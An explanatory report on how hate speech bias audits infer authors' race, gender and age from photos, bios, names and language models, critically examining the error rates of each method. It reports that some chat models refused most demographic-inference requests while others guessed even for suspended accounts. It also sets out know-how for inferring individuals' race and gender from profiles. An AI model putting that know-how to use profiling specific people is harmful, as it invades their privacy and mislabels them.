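Accuracy measured on 50 people is only a rough estimate. The usual formula for the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of people. For race in English, p is 0.90 and n is 50, so the standard error is 0.042, and doubling it gives a margin of about 8 points either way. The table shows 95% confidence intervals from Wilson's formula, a variant that never goes above 100%.

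| Language | Age | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% (74–93) | 90% (79–96) | 94% (84–98) |
| Italian | 82% (69–90) | 96% (87–99) | 98% (90–100) |
| Polish | 88% (76–94) | 96% (87–99) | 98% (90–100) |
| Portuguese | 82% (69–90) | 78% (65–87) | 92% (81–97) |
| Spanish | 76% (63–86) | 82% (69–90) | 90% (79–96) |
| All five | 82.8% (78–87) | 88.4% (84–92) | 94.4% (91–97) |

(The Polish intervals are too wide, because the check covered more than half of the 86 Polish authors.)

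So the English race labels could be wrong for between one author in 25 and one in five. The high Italian figure for race is close to meaningless because Face++ labelled 98.1% of the Italian authors white. A random 50 would include about one person it had labelled non-white, and a tool that labelled everyone white would probably have done just as well. Race accuracy was lowest in Portuguese and Spanish, where the groups were balanced and the tool had to distinguish between them. Huang and colleagues don't report whether Face++ made more mistakes on white or non-white faces, which an auditor would need to know to correct for those mistakes.

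A bigger limitation is that the workers looked at the same photos as the software, and the researchers acknowledge that the workers' annotations are not ground truth. The check therefore measures how well Face++ agrees with the group that people perceive in the photo. If someone's profile photo shows a favourite singer, Face++ and three workers can all agree on the singer's race and still be wrong about the author. Agreement among the workers was 98% on gender but only 80% on race and on age.

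Errors also become more likely when an audit combines labels. At the English accuracy rates, all three photo-based labels would match the workers' judgment for only about 73% of authors (0.86 × 0.90 × 0.94), assuming errors on the three attributes are independent.

### The measured gaps

Huang and colleagues randomly split the tweets into 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. They compared a logistic regression, which adds up weights for words and short phrases, with two kinds of neural network and with BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Their measure was the equality difference, which is normally the gap between the two groups' rates when there are only two groups.

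For race in English, the equality difference in FPR was 5.6 points for logistic regression, 6.3 for the recurrent neural network and 0.9 for BERT. BERT's small difference is weak evidence of fairness because the model had hardly learned the task. Its AUC was 0.581, compared with 0.920 for logistic regression and 0.5 for random scoring. In the other four languages, BERT's AUC was between 0.474 and 0.524. A classifier that flags tweets almost at random will wrongly flag about the same share of every group's harmless tweets, so its equality difference will be close to zero.

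Later work shows that the fault lay in how this BERT was trained. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model and Evaluation*, trained a multilingual BERT on the same English data and got an AUC of 0.932. Its equality difference was about 4.9 points for race (close to the logistic regression's), 5.0 for gender and 9.8 for age. In *HateDebias*, Lin and colleagues (a team with the same lead author) trained an English BERT on the fully labelled tweets and got 4.4 points for race, 4.8 for gender and 7.8 for age. These results show that working classifiers produce a gap of roughly 4 to 6 points between the two labelled racial groups. They don't independently confirm that classifiers treat authors differently by race, because all the studies use the same tweets and the same Face++ labels.

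*Model and Evaluation* calls the low bias of a poorly trained model "false fairness", and its Italian results are a clear example. The researchers applied a published debiasing method to their multilingual model. In Italian, the equality difference for age fell to 2.0 points, but the model's AUC was 0.497, no better than chance. In English, the debiased model still worked, with an AUC of 0.898, but the equality difference for age rose to 11.3 points.

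In English, sampling error is too small to explain the race gap. The test set held about 12,500 tweets, of which roughly 7,900 were harmless. If 10% of those were wrongly flagged, the margin of error on a gap between two groups of equal size would be a little over 1 point, or about 2 points if only 40% of the tweets had labels. A gap of 5.6 points is well outside that margin, but the difference between 5.6 and 6.3 is too small to rank the two classifiers. The Portuguese test set held only about 220 harmless tweets, and if 20% of those were wrongly flagged, the margin would be around 10 points. This is consistent with the varying results in *Model and Evaluation*, where the equality difference for age in Portuguese ranged from 1.3 to 34.2 points depending on the training method.

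The Polish results have a different problem, which is that the 10,919 tweets came from just 86 owners of popular accounts. If the published percentages count authors, about nine of the 86 were labelled non-white, so a gap between white and non-white authors would mostly reflect how those nine people tweet. Splitting the tweets at random also puts the same people in the training and test data, so a classifier can learn the habits of individual authors.

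Photo-based labels don't remove annotator bias. Part of the English data comes from the Founta dataset, whose annotators marked most tweets in African American English as toxic. If the annotators were too harsh, the false positive rate for people who wrote such tweets will look too low.

Like any equality difference, these figures don't show the direction of the gap. The words that went with each label in this corpus suggest that the classifiers wrongly flagged white authors more often than non-white authors, the opposite of what the dialect audits suggest.

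### The slurs in the "white" column

Before training any hate speech classifiers, Huang and colleagues tested whether the English tweets predicted their authors' labels. A logistic regression that used only a tweet's words beat a 50% baseline by 11.7 points for race, 11.7 for gender, 16.1 for age and 16.7 for country. The country result may be overstated, because guessing "United States" for everyone would be right for 59.9% of authors. The tweets carried some information about the labels even though the labels didn't come from them, which is how a classifier that uses only text can end up treating the groups differently.

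Huang and colleagues then listed the ten most predictive words for each group. The list for white authors included two forms of the n-word, a sexist insult and several swear words. The list for everyone else included "feminism", "feminist", "feminists", "abuse", "blocked", "gg" and "freebsd". Davidson and colleagues had found the reverse for the n-word, which was fifteen times as frequent in Black-aligned tweets as in white-aligned ones. Huang and colleagues take this contradiction as a sign that their approach avoided the confounding that comes from guessing race from text.

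The objection to the earlier figure has some merit, since the dialect model uses the n-word itself to sort tweets. But the model first linked the word to Black authors through census data on where people lived, independently of any hate speech labels. The two methods disagree about who uses the word, so at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. The n-word could also have ended up in the white column in several other ways.

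Merging the groups could have made non-white authors appear to use the word less often than white authors. If Black authors use it three times as often as white authors, and Asian and Latino authors use it half as often as white authors, the average for the merged non-white group will be lower than for white authors whenever Black authors make up less than a fifth of that group. This explanation works only if the true difference between Black and white authors is fairly modest. If Black authors used the word fifteen times as often, they would have to make up less than about 3% of the non-white group.

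Wrong labels are a weaker explanation on their own. If Face++ mislabelled people at random, the difference between the two groups would shrink, but it wouldn't reverse unless Face++ was wrong more often than right. Errors could still help reverse it in combination with merging, because every Black author labelled white shifts some uses of the word to the white group's count.

Gender may also be involved. Four of the ten words most predictive of white authors, including a form of the n-word, are also among the ten most predictive of men. Maronikolakis and colleagues found that annotators disproportionately marked masculine tweets as hateful or offensive. If the authors labelled white in this corpus were more often men, some of the words that seem to reflect race could reflect gender instead.

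A few prolific people seem to have had a large influence on the list for non-white authors, which includes "FreeBSD" and "gg". FreeBSD is an operating system, and "gg" probably refers to Gamergate, an online harassment campaign that began in 2014. Tens of thousands of non-white Twitter users are unlikely to share these words. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) records that the creators of the Waseem–Hovy dataset searched for racist and sexist terms and hashtags, although Huang and colleagues describe every dataset except the Polish one as a random collection. Garg and colleagues warn that sampling by search terms creates spurious links between words and labels. A search for hashtags about feminism will return many tweets by people who argue about feminism every day. The average of 1.3 tweets per author doesn't rule out the influence of a few prolific people. After counting one tweet for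 each of the 64,067 authors, 19,010 tweets are left, and a few dozen people could have written most of them.

The figures in *HateDebias* fit this explanation. According to Huang and colleagues, 49.5% of the English authors were labelled non-white and 49.9% female. In the fully labelled training tweets that Lin and colleagues used, the shares were 66.5% and 62.0%. A few very active authors labelled as non-white women would raise both shares among tweets without much affecting the shares among authors. But this isn't proof, because people who state their location may differ from those who don't.

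A more mundane possibility is that someone mixed up the codes for white and non-white. Huang and colleagues say they ranked words by mutual information, which measures how strongly a word is associated with an author's group. The score doesn't show which of the two groups uses a word more, so a word common among white authors and rare among the rest gets the same score as one with the opposite pattern. Assigning words to columns takes a further step, which they don't describe. A mix-up in that step, or in the codes, would have been enough to put the slurs in the wrong column. Someone with the original Face++ outputs could settle this quickly.

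The prolific authors seem the most likely explanation for the words in the non-white column, and merging or a coding error seems the most likely explanation for the n-word. Neither explanation is certain, but the slur result has too many plausible explanations to count as evidence that photo-based labels are better than dialect labels. Labels that are independent of the text can still be wrong, and the way the tweets were collected can still link them to topics.

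If the lists are right, the classifiers may have wrongly flagged the authors labelled white more often in this corpus, because classifiers tend to flag swearing and slurs. If the columns were swapped, the 5.6-point gap probably runs in the direction the dialect audits would predict. Publishing the false positive rate for each group would have removed the ambiguity.

### Later studies of the same corpus

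Other researchers used the English data because few hate speech datasets have several labels for each author. Most used the labels to train fairer classifiers as well as to test existing ones.

Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, asked whether a classifier that treats men and women alike, and white and non-white authors alike, could still fail a combination such as non-white women. They used the roughly 33,000 tweets with all four labels and measured the share of hateful tweets that the classifier caught, so their results cover missed hate but not false alarms. With an ordinary classifier, a group's rate differed from the overall rate by 10.2 points on average and by 33.8 points in the worst case.

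The researchers then trained classifiers to keep these differences small, accepting a slight loss of overall performance. Limiting the differences for each attribute separately reduced the average to 4.8 points but left a worst case of 23.0. Also limiting them for combinations of attributes raised the average to 5.9 points but cut the worst case to 13.5. An audit that checks race and gender separately can therefore miss bias against a group defined by both.

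In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) compared false positive rates across combinations of the four labels. An ordinary classifier wrongly flagged 18% of harmless tweets in the best-treated group and 47% in the worst-treated one. This 29-point gap is much wider than the 4 to 6 points between white and non-white authors, but some of it may be an artefact. The test set's 5,032 tweets were split among all the combinations, and comparing the highest and lowest of many noisy rates exaggerates the spread. The labels are also less reliable for combinations than for single attributes.

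Maheshwari and colleagues were mainly interested in "leveling down", which means closing a gap by making results worse for some group instead of better for the worst-off one. For example, a classifier that catches 50% of one group's hateful posts and 60% of another's has a smaller gap than one that catches 65% and 95%, but it is worse for both groups. The researchers tested four debiasing methods on the tweets. Two raised the worst-off group's false positive rate, to 49% and 51%, and a third barely changed anything.

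The fourth method removes the information in the text that helps predict the author's labels. It lowered the worst group's FPR to 38%, but this varied widely between training runs. Much of its apparent fairness came from making the classifier worse. In a parallel test on hateful tweets, the method cut the share caught from 77% to 38% in the worst-served group and from 96% to 73% in the best-served group.

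*Model and Evaluation* reports that training one model on several languages at once significantly reduced bias compared with training a separate model for each language. For English, the equality difference for age fell from 9.8 to 5.8 points. But the paper's tables give the combined model exactly the same figures for age as for gender in all five languages, to four decimal places. At least one set must be a copying error, so the claimed improvement needs checking.

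*HateDebias* simulates a platform that discovers one kind of bias after another and has to retrain its classifier each time. It splits the data into four parts and trains the classifier to reduce the gap for a different attribute on each. Without any debiasing, the average equality difference over the four attributes after this step-by-step training was 6.2 points. The best version of Lin and colleagues' method reduced this to 4.4, but accuracy fell from 86.7% to 83.9%. The gaps for age, gender and country narrowed, while the gap for race grew from 4.5 to 4.8 points. Training on all four attributes at once with an existing method achieved the same 4.4-point average with no loss of accuracy.

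The paper also does not clearly separate author bias from target bias. It marks an example tweet that mentions an "old man" as showing age bias, although the age label in the data describes the tweet's author, not the person mentioned.

The origin of the labels became less clear as studies reused the corpus. *HateDebias* states that they came from Face++. Subramanian and colleagues describe them as "demographic group identity indicators for the tweet authors", and Maheshwari and colleagues write that the tweets are "annotated with 4 demographic factors". Readers of either description could easily mistake the labels for self-reports. Maheshwari and colleagues caution that such datasets reduce race and gender to two values each and ignore people of mixed heritage and non-binary people. But a classifier trained to equalise errors across these labels is, at best, fair between the groups Face++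 assigned people to from their photos.

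## What can a profile description reveal about its author?

A profile description, or bio, may include the author's own statement of race, gender or age, which dialect scores and photo labels can't provide. An auditor can use a bio such as "Black woman, nurse, Atlanta" to place its author in a self-identified group. But few people write such descriptions, and programs have trouble telling whether a word like "black" refers to race or to something else, as in "black coffee". Wood-Doughty and colleagues tried to address both problems by collecting statements of race from descriptions and using them to train models that predict the race of other users.

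### Finding people who state their race

The researchers took a 1% sample of tweets from July 2011 to July 2019 and kept the users whose profile description contained one of ten words: black, african-american, white, caucasian, asian, hispanic, latin, latina, latino or latinx. They left out national origins such as "Colombian" and smaller groups such as Native Americans. The search matched 2.67 million users, 2.50 million of whom matched exactly one racial or ethnic group. More than half of those matched "Black", partly because "black" is also a colour word.

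Four filters then removed likely false matches. Precision here is the share of the remaining users who really are stating their own race.

| Filter | Example of a false match | Users removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 76.7% |
| Other colours | "black and gold forever" | 314,000 | 78.6% |
| Plural nouns | "white people" | 212,000 | 76.7% |
| Stock phrases (a list of 286) | "black sheep" | 281,000 | 82.5% |
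| Quotation marks | a keyword inside a quotation | 4,000 | 78.6% |
| All four | | 784,000 | 86.8% |

The improvement in precision from 76.7% to 86.8% probably comes from only a few descriptions. The researchers measured precision on 394 descriptions they had labelled by hand, counting only those that also passed the self-report score test. The percentages match 33 genuine self-reports out of 43, 42, 40 and 38 descriptions. If those were the counts, the filters together removed five wrong descriptions, and the true precision after filtering could be anywhere from about 73% to 94%.

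### The "Black farmer" and the "Black beans farmer"

The self-report score measures whether the words near a racial keyword are ones that people use to describe themselves. To find such words, Wood-Doughty and colleagues searched 177 million descriptions for phrases like "I'm a farmer". They then scored each description that contained a keyword:

score = sum over w of (1 / D_w) × (S_w / N_w)

Here w ranges over the self-report words within five words of the keyword. D_w is the distance from the keyword to w, S_w is how often w appears in phrases like "I'm a ...", and N_w is how often w appears overall. The researchers kept descriptions that scored at least 0.35.

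Suppose 40% of all uses of "farmer" follow "I'm a" (an invented figure). In "Black farmer", the distance between the two words is one, so the score is 1 × 0.4 = 0.40 and the description stays in. In "Black beans farmer", the distance between "Black" and "farmer" is two, so the score is ½ × 0.4 = 0.20 and the description drops out. The filter for plural nouns would also have removed it.

The score can also be wrong because it adds together values from several words. If the shares for "lover" and "dad" were 50% and 40%, "Black coffee lover, dad" would score 0.25 + 0.13 = 0.38. Unless "black coffee" is on the list of stock phrases, the program would label this man Black whatever his race.

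On a second set of hand-labelled descriptions, the score was right for only 72.4%. The researchers write that they drew this set from their filtered data. If every description in it had passed the threshold, 72.4% is also the precision, and more than a quarter of the labels are not self-reports. The people checking the descriptions agreed less often than on the first set, so some descriptions are ambiguous even to human readers.

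The score cut the 1.72 million users left after the filters to 228,000. By 2019 only 135,000 of those accounts were still available.

Stated ages are rare too. For *DADIT*, a dataset of Italian Twitter users, Lupo, Bose and colleagues (2024) searched the descriptions and tweets of 2.1 million people for a stated age or birth year and found one for about 33,000 (1.6%). They also cite a Pew survey in which almost 27% of American adults on Twitter had no profile text. An audit that used only stated labels would leave out nearly everyone, so researchers train models on the few users who state them.

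### What models learn from self-reports

Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained three kinds of model, using profile descriptions only to label each author's race, not as input. One kind used the author's name, a single tweet and account details such as the number of followers. The other two used up to 200 recent tweets, either as word counts or as numerical summaries from a small version of the language model BERT. The researchers compared training on these self-reports with training on about 2,000 users whose race crowd workers had guessed. They tested all the models on data from Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar, who had surveyed Twitter users about their race.

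On a test with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people, the best model scored 52.6%, where chance is 25%. It used BERT and was trained on both crowd workers' labels and self-reports. Without the self-reports, it scored 43.7%.

Its accuracy varied widely by group. It correctly labelled about 67% of the Black participants, 59% of the Asian ones, 50% of the white ones and 26% of the Hispanic ones. It called more Hispanic people white (31%) or Asian (27%) than Hispanic. (These figures come from a table of the model's errors that adds up to 50.8% correct instead of 52.6%, so the table may describe a slightly different run.)

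A "Black" label from this model would be less reliable in a population where most people are white. Of every 1,000 people in the full survey data, 808 were white and 95 were Black. At the error rates above, the model would label 64 of the 95 Black people as Black, along with about 128 white people and 13 others. Fewer than a third of the people labeled Black would be Black.

Overall accuracy can hide this kind of failure. The next table shows the model based on word counts, tested on the full survey data.

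| Training labels | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers' guesses | 95.1% | 49.8% | 0.9% | 19.1% | 83.2% |
| Self-reports, equal numbers per group | 41.1% | 77.1% | 16.7% | 51.3% | 43.3% |
| Both | 81.1% | 68.7% | 20.1% | 30.1% | 74.6% |

The model in the first row has the highest overall accuracy but identified almost none of the Hispanic participants. Of 1,000 people, it would correctly label 768 of the 808 white people, 47 of the 95 Black people, 7 of the 36 Asian people and about 1 of the 61 Hispanic people. That makes 823 correct labels, close to the reported 83.2%, and 93% of them are for white people. Labelling everyone white would be 80.8% accurate. Training on self-reports cut overall accuracy almost in half but improved the results for all three minority groups, so an auditor studying those groups would pick the wrong model by going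 by overall accuracy.

### People who state their race may not be typical

Self-reports, even accurate ones, come only from people who chose to make them. Black users outnumbered white users in the filtered self-reports, 45.9% to 42.2%, while white people outnumbered Black people by more than eight to one in the survey. The survey's recruitment favoured white participants, and some of the "Black" labels are false matches that the filtering missed, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Black users mention their race far more often than white users do.

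White people who write "white" in their bio may be unusual. Donald Trump's account name was among the five words that most distinguished the tweets of users labelled white from those of the other groups. Wood-Doughty and colleagues point out that such differences could reflect either race or who decides to state it, and that their data can't separate the two.

People who state their race also use Twitter differently from other users. Between 49% and 56% of each group in the filtered data had turned on location tagging, compared with 33% of a random sample of a million accounts. About 60% of their tweets mentioned another user, compared with 22% in the random sample. Bots and spam in the random sample may explain part of these differences.

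An audit of people who state their group can mislead even when every label is correct, because these people may be a skewed sample, with harmless posts that are wrongly flagged at a different rate from other people's. In an invented example, suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts by white authors overall, but 12% of those by white authors who announce their race, perhaps because they argue about politics more. If the rate for Black authors is 10% whether or not they announce their race, the true gap is 5 points against Black authors, but an audit of self-reporters would find a gap of 2 points against white authors.

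Pronouns raise the same problem, because an auditor who infers gender from "she/her" or "he/him" measures only how the classifier treats people who display pronouns, who may well write about different subjects from people who don't. Training a model on self-reports widens coverage but doesn't remove the problem, because the model learns from the writing of people who state their group and is then applied to people who don't.

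### M3: description, names and photo together

The best-known tool that combines parts of a profile is M3, which Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*. It uses the display name, account handle, description and profile photo to infer gender (male or female), age band (18 and under, 19–29, 30–39, or 40 and over) and whether the account belongs to an organisation. It doesn't infer race, so it can't support an audit of racial bias on its own.

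M3 does not use tweets, because Wang and colleagues wanted a tool that works for people who appear in the data only once. Like Huang and colleagues, they also wanted to avoid labelling people by the text that a later analysis would study.

The training labels came largely from self-reports. The researchers searched descriptions in five languages for phrases such as "mother of two wonderful kids" or "26 y/o dude", and added ages from birthday tweets. They then replaced the revealing word with a blank marker so that the model had to learn from the rest of the profile. To cover 32 languages, they translated descriptions word by word and trained the text model on new accounts whose gender the photo model had labeled with at least 90% confidence. They also randomly hid some inputs during training so that M3 could handle a profile with no photo or no description.

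The table gives M3's macro-F1 scores on two test sets. Macro-F1 combines precision with the share of each group that the model finds, and it weights every group equally. A perfect score is 1.

| Inputs | Gender, self-reports | Age, self-reports | Gender, 32 languages | Age, 32 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.918 | 0.522 | 0.915 | 0.425 |
| No photo | 0.905 | 0.493 | 0.862 | 0.372 |
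| Photo only | 0.743 | 0.349 | 0.837 | 0.359 |
| Most common answer for everyone | 0.377 | 0.214 | 0.334 | 0.187 |

M3 predicts gender well and age poorly. The text contributes more than the photo, especially on the mostly English self-reports. But neither test shows how well M3 predicts the self-identified groups of ordinary users. The self-reports cover only people who had stated their gender or age. The researchers blanked out words like "mother" in these people's bios, but other clues to gender, such as "wife", may have remained. In the other test, crowd workers judged 4,732 profiles, so the labels are perceived groups, and the workers often disagreed about age.

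M3 also makes more mistakes on darker-skinned people. On a standard set of face photos, it correctly identified the gender of 99.3% of lighter-skinned people and 93.4% of darker-skinned people. Wang and colleagues' figures show that it recognised 99.7% of darker-skinned men and only 86.0% of darker-skinned women, although they write that it was least accurate for the men. It labelled the other 14% of the women male, which made its "male" label less reliable.

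Most of what M3 gets from text seems to come from names. Lupo and colleagues tested it on 1,119 Italian users, with names removed and any stated age hidden. From the description alone, M3 identified gender correctly for 67.7% of users, compared with 64.4% from always choosing the more common gender. It identified the age band correctly for 16.4%, compared with 46.8% from always choosing the most common band. Adding the photo raised M3's accuracy to 83.1% for gender and 53.7% for age. A model that Lupo and colleagues trained on Italian descriptions and tweets reached 88.1% and 66.4%, but using it in a hate speech audit would bring back the circularity of labelling authors by their posts.

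### Language models as profile readers

General-purpose language models can attempt this task without special training. Lupo and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, a few labelled examples and the Italian descriptions. It got gender right for 72.8% of the users and age for 20.3%. Later studies tested newer models and gave them names as well. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* gave OpenAI's GPT-5 more of each profile at each step, but used the older GPT-4o for the last step because it could process photos.

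| Information given | Race | Gender | Age (six bands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 69% | 94% | 35% |
| + description | 72% | 94% | 44% |
| + one tweet | 77% | 95% | 51% |
| + two more tweets | 80% | 97% | 52% |
| + photo | 85% | 98% | 58% |

The description helped most with age, through phrases such as "college student" or "retired engineer". It improved accuracy on race by 3 percentage points, or about eight people out of 263, and did not improve accuracy on gender. With names alone, the model identified white and Black users relatively well but often confused Hispanic users with white ones and Asian users with the "Other" category. Even with every input, it got all three labels right for only 49% of users. The newer system was still more accurate than M3 on age (66% to 51%) and gender (98% to 94%) when it used names, description and photo, and M3's broader age bands.

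These figures are almost certainly too high for ordinary profiles. The researchers dropped anyone whose race, gender or age was unclear, and a tool is most likely to get those people wrong. The annotators also used first names to decide gender, so a model that uses first names is partly tested on labels based on the same names.

Accuracy was lower on people who had given their own gender in a survey. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* gave GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 the handles of 1,384 of these people and let the models look up the accounts. GPT-4o got gender right for 78% and o3 for 79%, and o3 was clearly better at identifying men than women. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 65% when the researchers replaced the handle with a link to the same profile. For age, o3 scored 90%, but one of the four bands ran from 25 to 64 and the median age in the original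 survey was 33, so putting everyone in that band would probably have scored well too.

### When the model declines to answer

Neither OpenAI model refused any of these requests. In a separate test on accounts the researchers had created, the models even answered for suspended accounts that showed only a name and a photo.

Other models often refuse to guess. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked three models to guess the demographics of 1,000 survey respondents from single posts, without profiles. GPT-4o Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused for 76% to 99% of posts, depending on the attribute. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered for 75% to 99%, but most of its apparent accuracy came from naming the most common group. For race, always answering "white" would have been right for 79% of respondents.

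Refusals also vary with the model and the input. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked models to infer the race of 17,998 North Carolina voters from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused for 21% and answered "Unknown" for another 29%. When it gave a label, it was correct 89.3% of the time, but it correctly labelled only 45.1% of all the voters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had refused most of Pagan and colleagues' requests, labelled 90.7% of the voters, and 78.6% of those labels were correct.

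Claude Haiku answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were younger than those in the full sample. Black voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years younger than white voters, but Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years. In a hate speech audit, the same pattern would mean comparing white authors of all ages with mostly younger Black authors, and a difference due to age could be mistaken for one due to race. Rewording the request didn't fix this, because every version Pipal and colleagues tried that reduced refusals also made the remaining answers less accurate.

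## How well do names predict gender and race, and whom do they mislabel?

Almost every account displays a name, and labels inferred from names avoid the circularity of dialect labels because they don't depend on the wording of the post. Names predict gender well for most men and women who use their real names. They predict race much less well, and surnames are especially poor at identifying Black Americans, the group that audits of racial bias study most often.

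### From a first name to a gender

The simplest tools look up a first name in a table. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, use the example of "Leslie". If 77% of the Leslies in the reference records are women, the tool gives a new Leslie a 77% chance of being a woman. Many users then assign each person the more likely gender, so they label every Leslie a woman, which is wrong for 23% of them. A bigger table wouldn't help, because the name is ambiguous.

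Tools differ in the labels they return. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) describes gender-guesser, a program that returns one of six: female, male, mostly female, mostly male, used about equally for both, and unknown. An auditor who wants two groups has to decide how to handle names that get any of the last four labels.

The records may also describe the wrong population. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. Lockhart and colleagues note that the gender mix varies even within one profession: women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association but 83% of its section on sex and gender. A table built from the whole membership would therefore probably undercount women in that section. An auditor who collected posts by searching for feminist hashtags would have the same problem.

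Gender inferred from names has mostly matched what men and women report about themselves. *Inferring Mobility of Care Travel Behavior From Transit Origin-Destination Data* (2022) reports that inferences from first names were correct for 94% of surveyed transit customers. The researchers chose not to limit the data to names with at least 90% confidence because that would have disproportionately excluded women and riders of color. In *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a name-based tool was correct for 98% of university faculty who identified as men or women. It was wrong for all 15 non-binary scholars because it has only two labels.

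### From a surname to a race

Tools that infer race from names usually start with the surname, because the US Census Bureau publishes the racial breakdown of people with each common surname. The 2010 table has 162,253 surnames, and the Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* has 156,621. The three examples below come from the 2010 figures in Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022), *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*.

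| Surname | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez | 0.6% | 0.5% | 94.1% | 4.8% | 1,094,924 |
| Washington | 0.3% | 91.6% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 177,386 |
| Lee | 43.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% | 37.3% | 693,023 |

Suppose an audit includes 1,000 authors named Lee, with the same racial mix as the Lees in the census. If the audit assigns each author the most likely race for that surname, it labels all of them Asian. The label is wrong for 562 of them, and the audit counts no Black, Hispanic or white Lees.

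The auditor could instead keep the probabilities and count each Lee as 0.438 of an Asian author, 0.169 of a Black author, 0.020 of a Hispanic author and 0.373 of a white author. The totals then come to 438, 169, 20 and 373, which is correct. But the estimated gap in error rates can still be wrong, because the auditor doesn't know which Lees belong to which group. If the classifier wrongly flagged only the Black Lees, this method would spread their flags over all four groups.

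Knowing where someone lives can sharpen the guess. The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which adjusts the surname's probabilities for the make-up of the area:

P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(race | area) / P(race)

The last two terms compare a group's share of the local population with its share of the national one. Suppose someone with the surname Lee lives in an area that is 60% Black, 30% white, 5% Asian and 5% Hispanic. Nationally, the 2010 surname data are 12.4% Black, 66.1% white, 5.0% Asian and 16.5% Hispanic. The two terms multiply the Black probability by 60/12.4, or 4.8, and the white one by 30/66.1, or 0.45. They leave the Asian probability the same and reduce the Hispanic one. After rescaling to total 100%, the probabilities are 57% Black, 31% Asian, 12% white and less than 1% Hispanic, so the most likely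 label changes from Asian to Black.

This calculation assumes that, within a racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live. BISG also tends to label members of minorities in wealthy neighborhoods as white (Dasanaike, 2026, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*). Auditors of social media posts rarely have an address to use.

A third kind of tool is trained to recognize letter patterns typical of each group, so it can label surnames that aren't in any table. It might label an unfamiliar name ending in "-ez" as Hispanic. NamePrism was trained on 74 million names paired with nationalities, and other tools were trained on voter files that record race. These models can label everyone, but they may not work well outside the population they were trained on. Pipal and colleagues found that one of them, rethnicity, correctly labeled 73.7% of North Carolina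 voters but only 55.8% of authors cited in political science journals. Part of that drop may be because the sample of authors was designed to include extra hard cases.

### What happens on Twitter

Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar, who had surveyed Twitter users about their race, also tested how well surnames predicted the answers. The census surname list covers 95.9% of Americans, but only 65.9% of the users had a surname in their name field that matched it. The researchers labelled users without a match white when they used the most likely race as the label, and gave them the average distribution when they used the full set of probabilities. The table shows the AUC for each group, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

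| Method | African American | Latino | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census surname, most likely race | 0.536 | 0.610 | 0.630 | 0.571 |
| Census surname, all probabilities | 0.634 | 0.710 | 0.736 | 0.678 |
| NamePrism, most likely race | 0.525 | 0.648 | 0.657 | 0.572 |
| NamePrism, all probabilities | 0.681 | 0.740 | 0.765 | 0.719 |

For a yes-or-no label, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of group members who get the label and the share of non-members who get it. The AUC of 0.536 for Black users therefore means that these shares differ by only 7.2 percentage points. If 1% of other users were labelled Black, only about 8% of Black users were. The difference for Latinos was 22 points.

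Keeping the probabilities helps because a surname can raise the probability of a race without making that race the most likely. A user named Lee is more likely than the average American to be Black, but labeling the user "Asian" discards that information. Some of the improvement may instead have come from training, because the researchers fed the probabilities into a model that they trained on the survey's own participants, whereas they took the single labels straight from the table.

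For African Americans, the best surname result was 0.681, far below the 0.866 that the same researchers got from the words in people's tweets. For Latinos, NamePrism's probabilities did slightly better than words.

Pseudonyms probably explain much of the missing third of users. Lockhart and colleagues point out that people use more nicknames in informal spaces and that trolls are more likely to use misleading pseudonyms. A pseudonym like "night owl" only lowers coverage, but one that looks like a real name produces a wrong label. For example, a fan who goes by "Denzel Washington" would be labelled Black whatever their race. Leaving out everyone without a recognisable name isn't safe either, because people who hide their names may post differently, as people who state their race in their profiles do.

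Labels for pseudonyms are also hard to check. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) compared a name tool with human judgments of user names on a programming forum. The tool labeled as female only 59% of the names that people had judged female. This rose to 83% after the researchers corrected some of the human judgments, which means that errors in those judgments caused much of the tool's apparent failure. Neither figure measures agreement with how the users themselves identify.

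### Why surnames miss Black Americans

Kozlowski and colleagues trace the problem to slavery. Enslavers imposed names on the people they enslaved, and relatives who had been sold away often kept those names in the hope of finding one another. Many Black and white Americans therefore share surnames. "Washington" is an exception, but only about 162,000 Black people had that name in the 2010 census. About 117,000 Black people were named Lee, and a lookup by most likely race would label all of them Asian.

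The relative size of the groups makes this worse. White Americans outnumber Black Americans by more than five to one in the surname data, so a lookup labels people with a given surname Black only if Black people are more than five times as likely as white people to have it.

Few surnames are that distinctive. When Pipal and colleagues looked up the surnames of 5,000 Black voters in North Carolina, the most likely label was "Black" for 16.7% of them and "white" for 82.0%. Adding the make-up of each voter's neighborhood raised the share labeled correctly to 62.8%.

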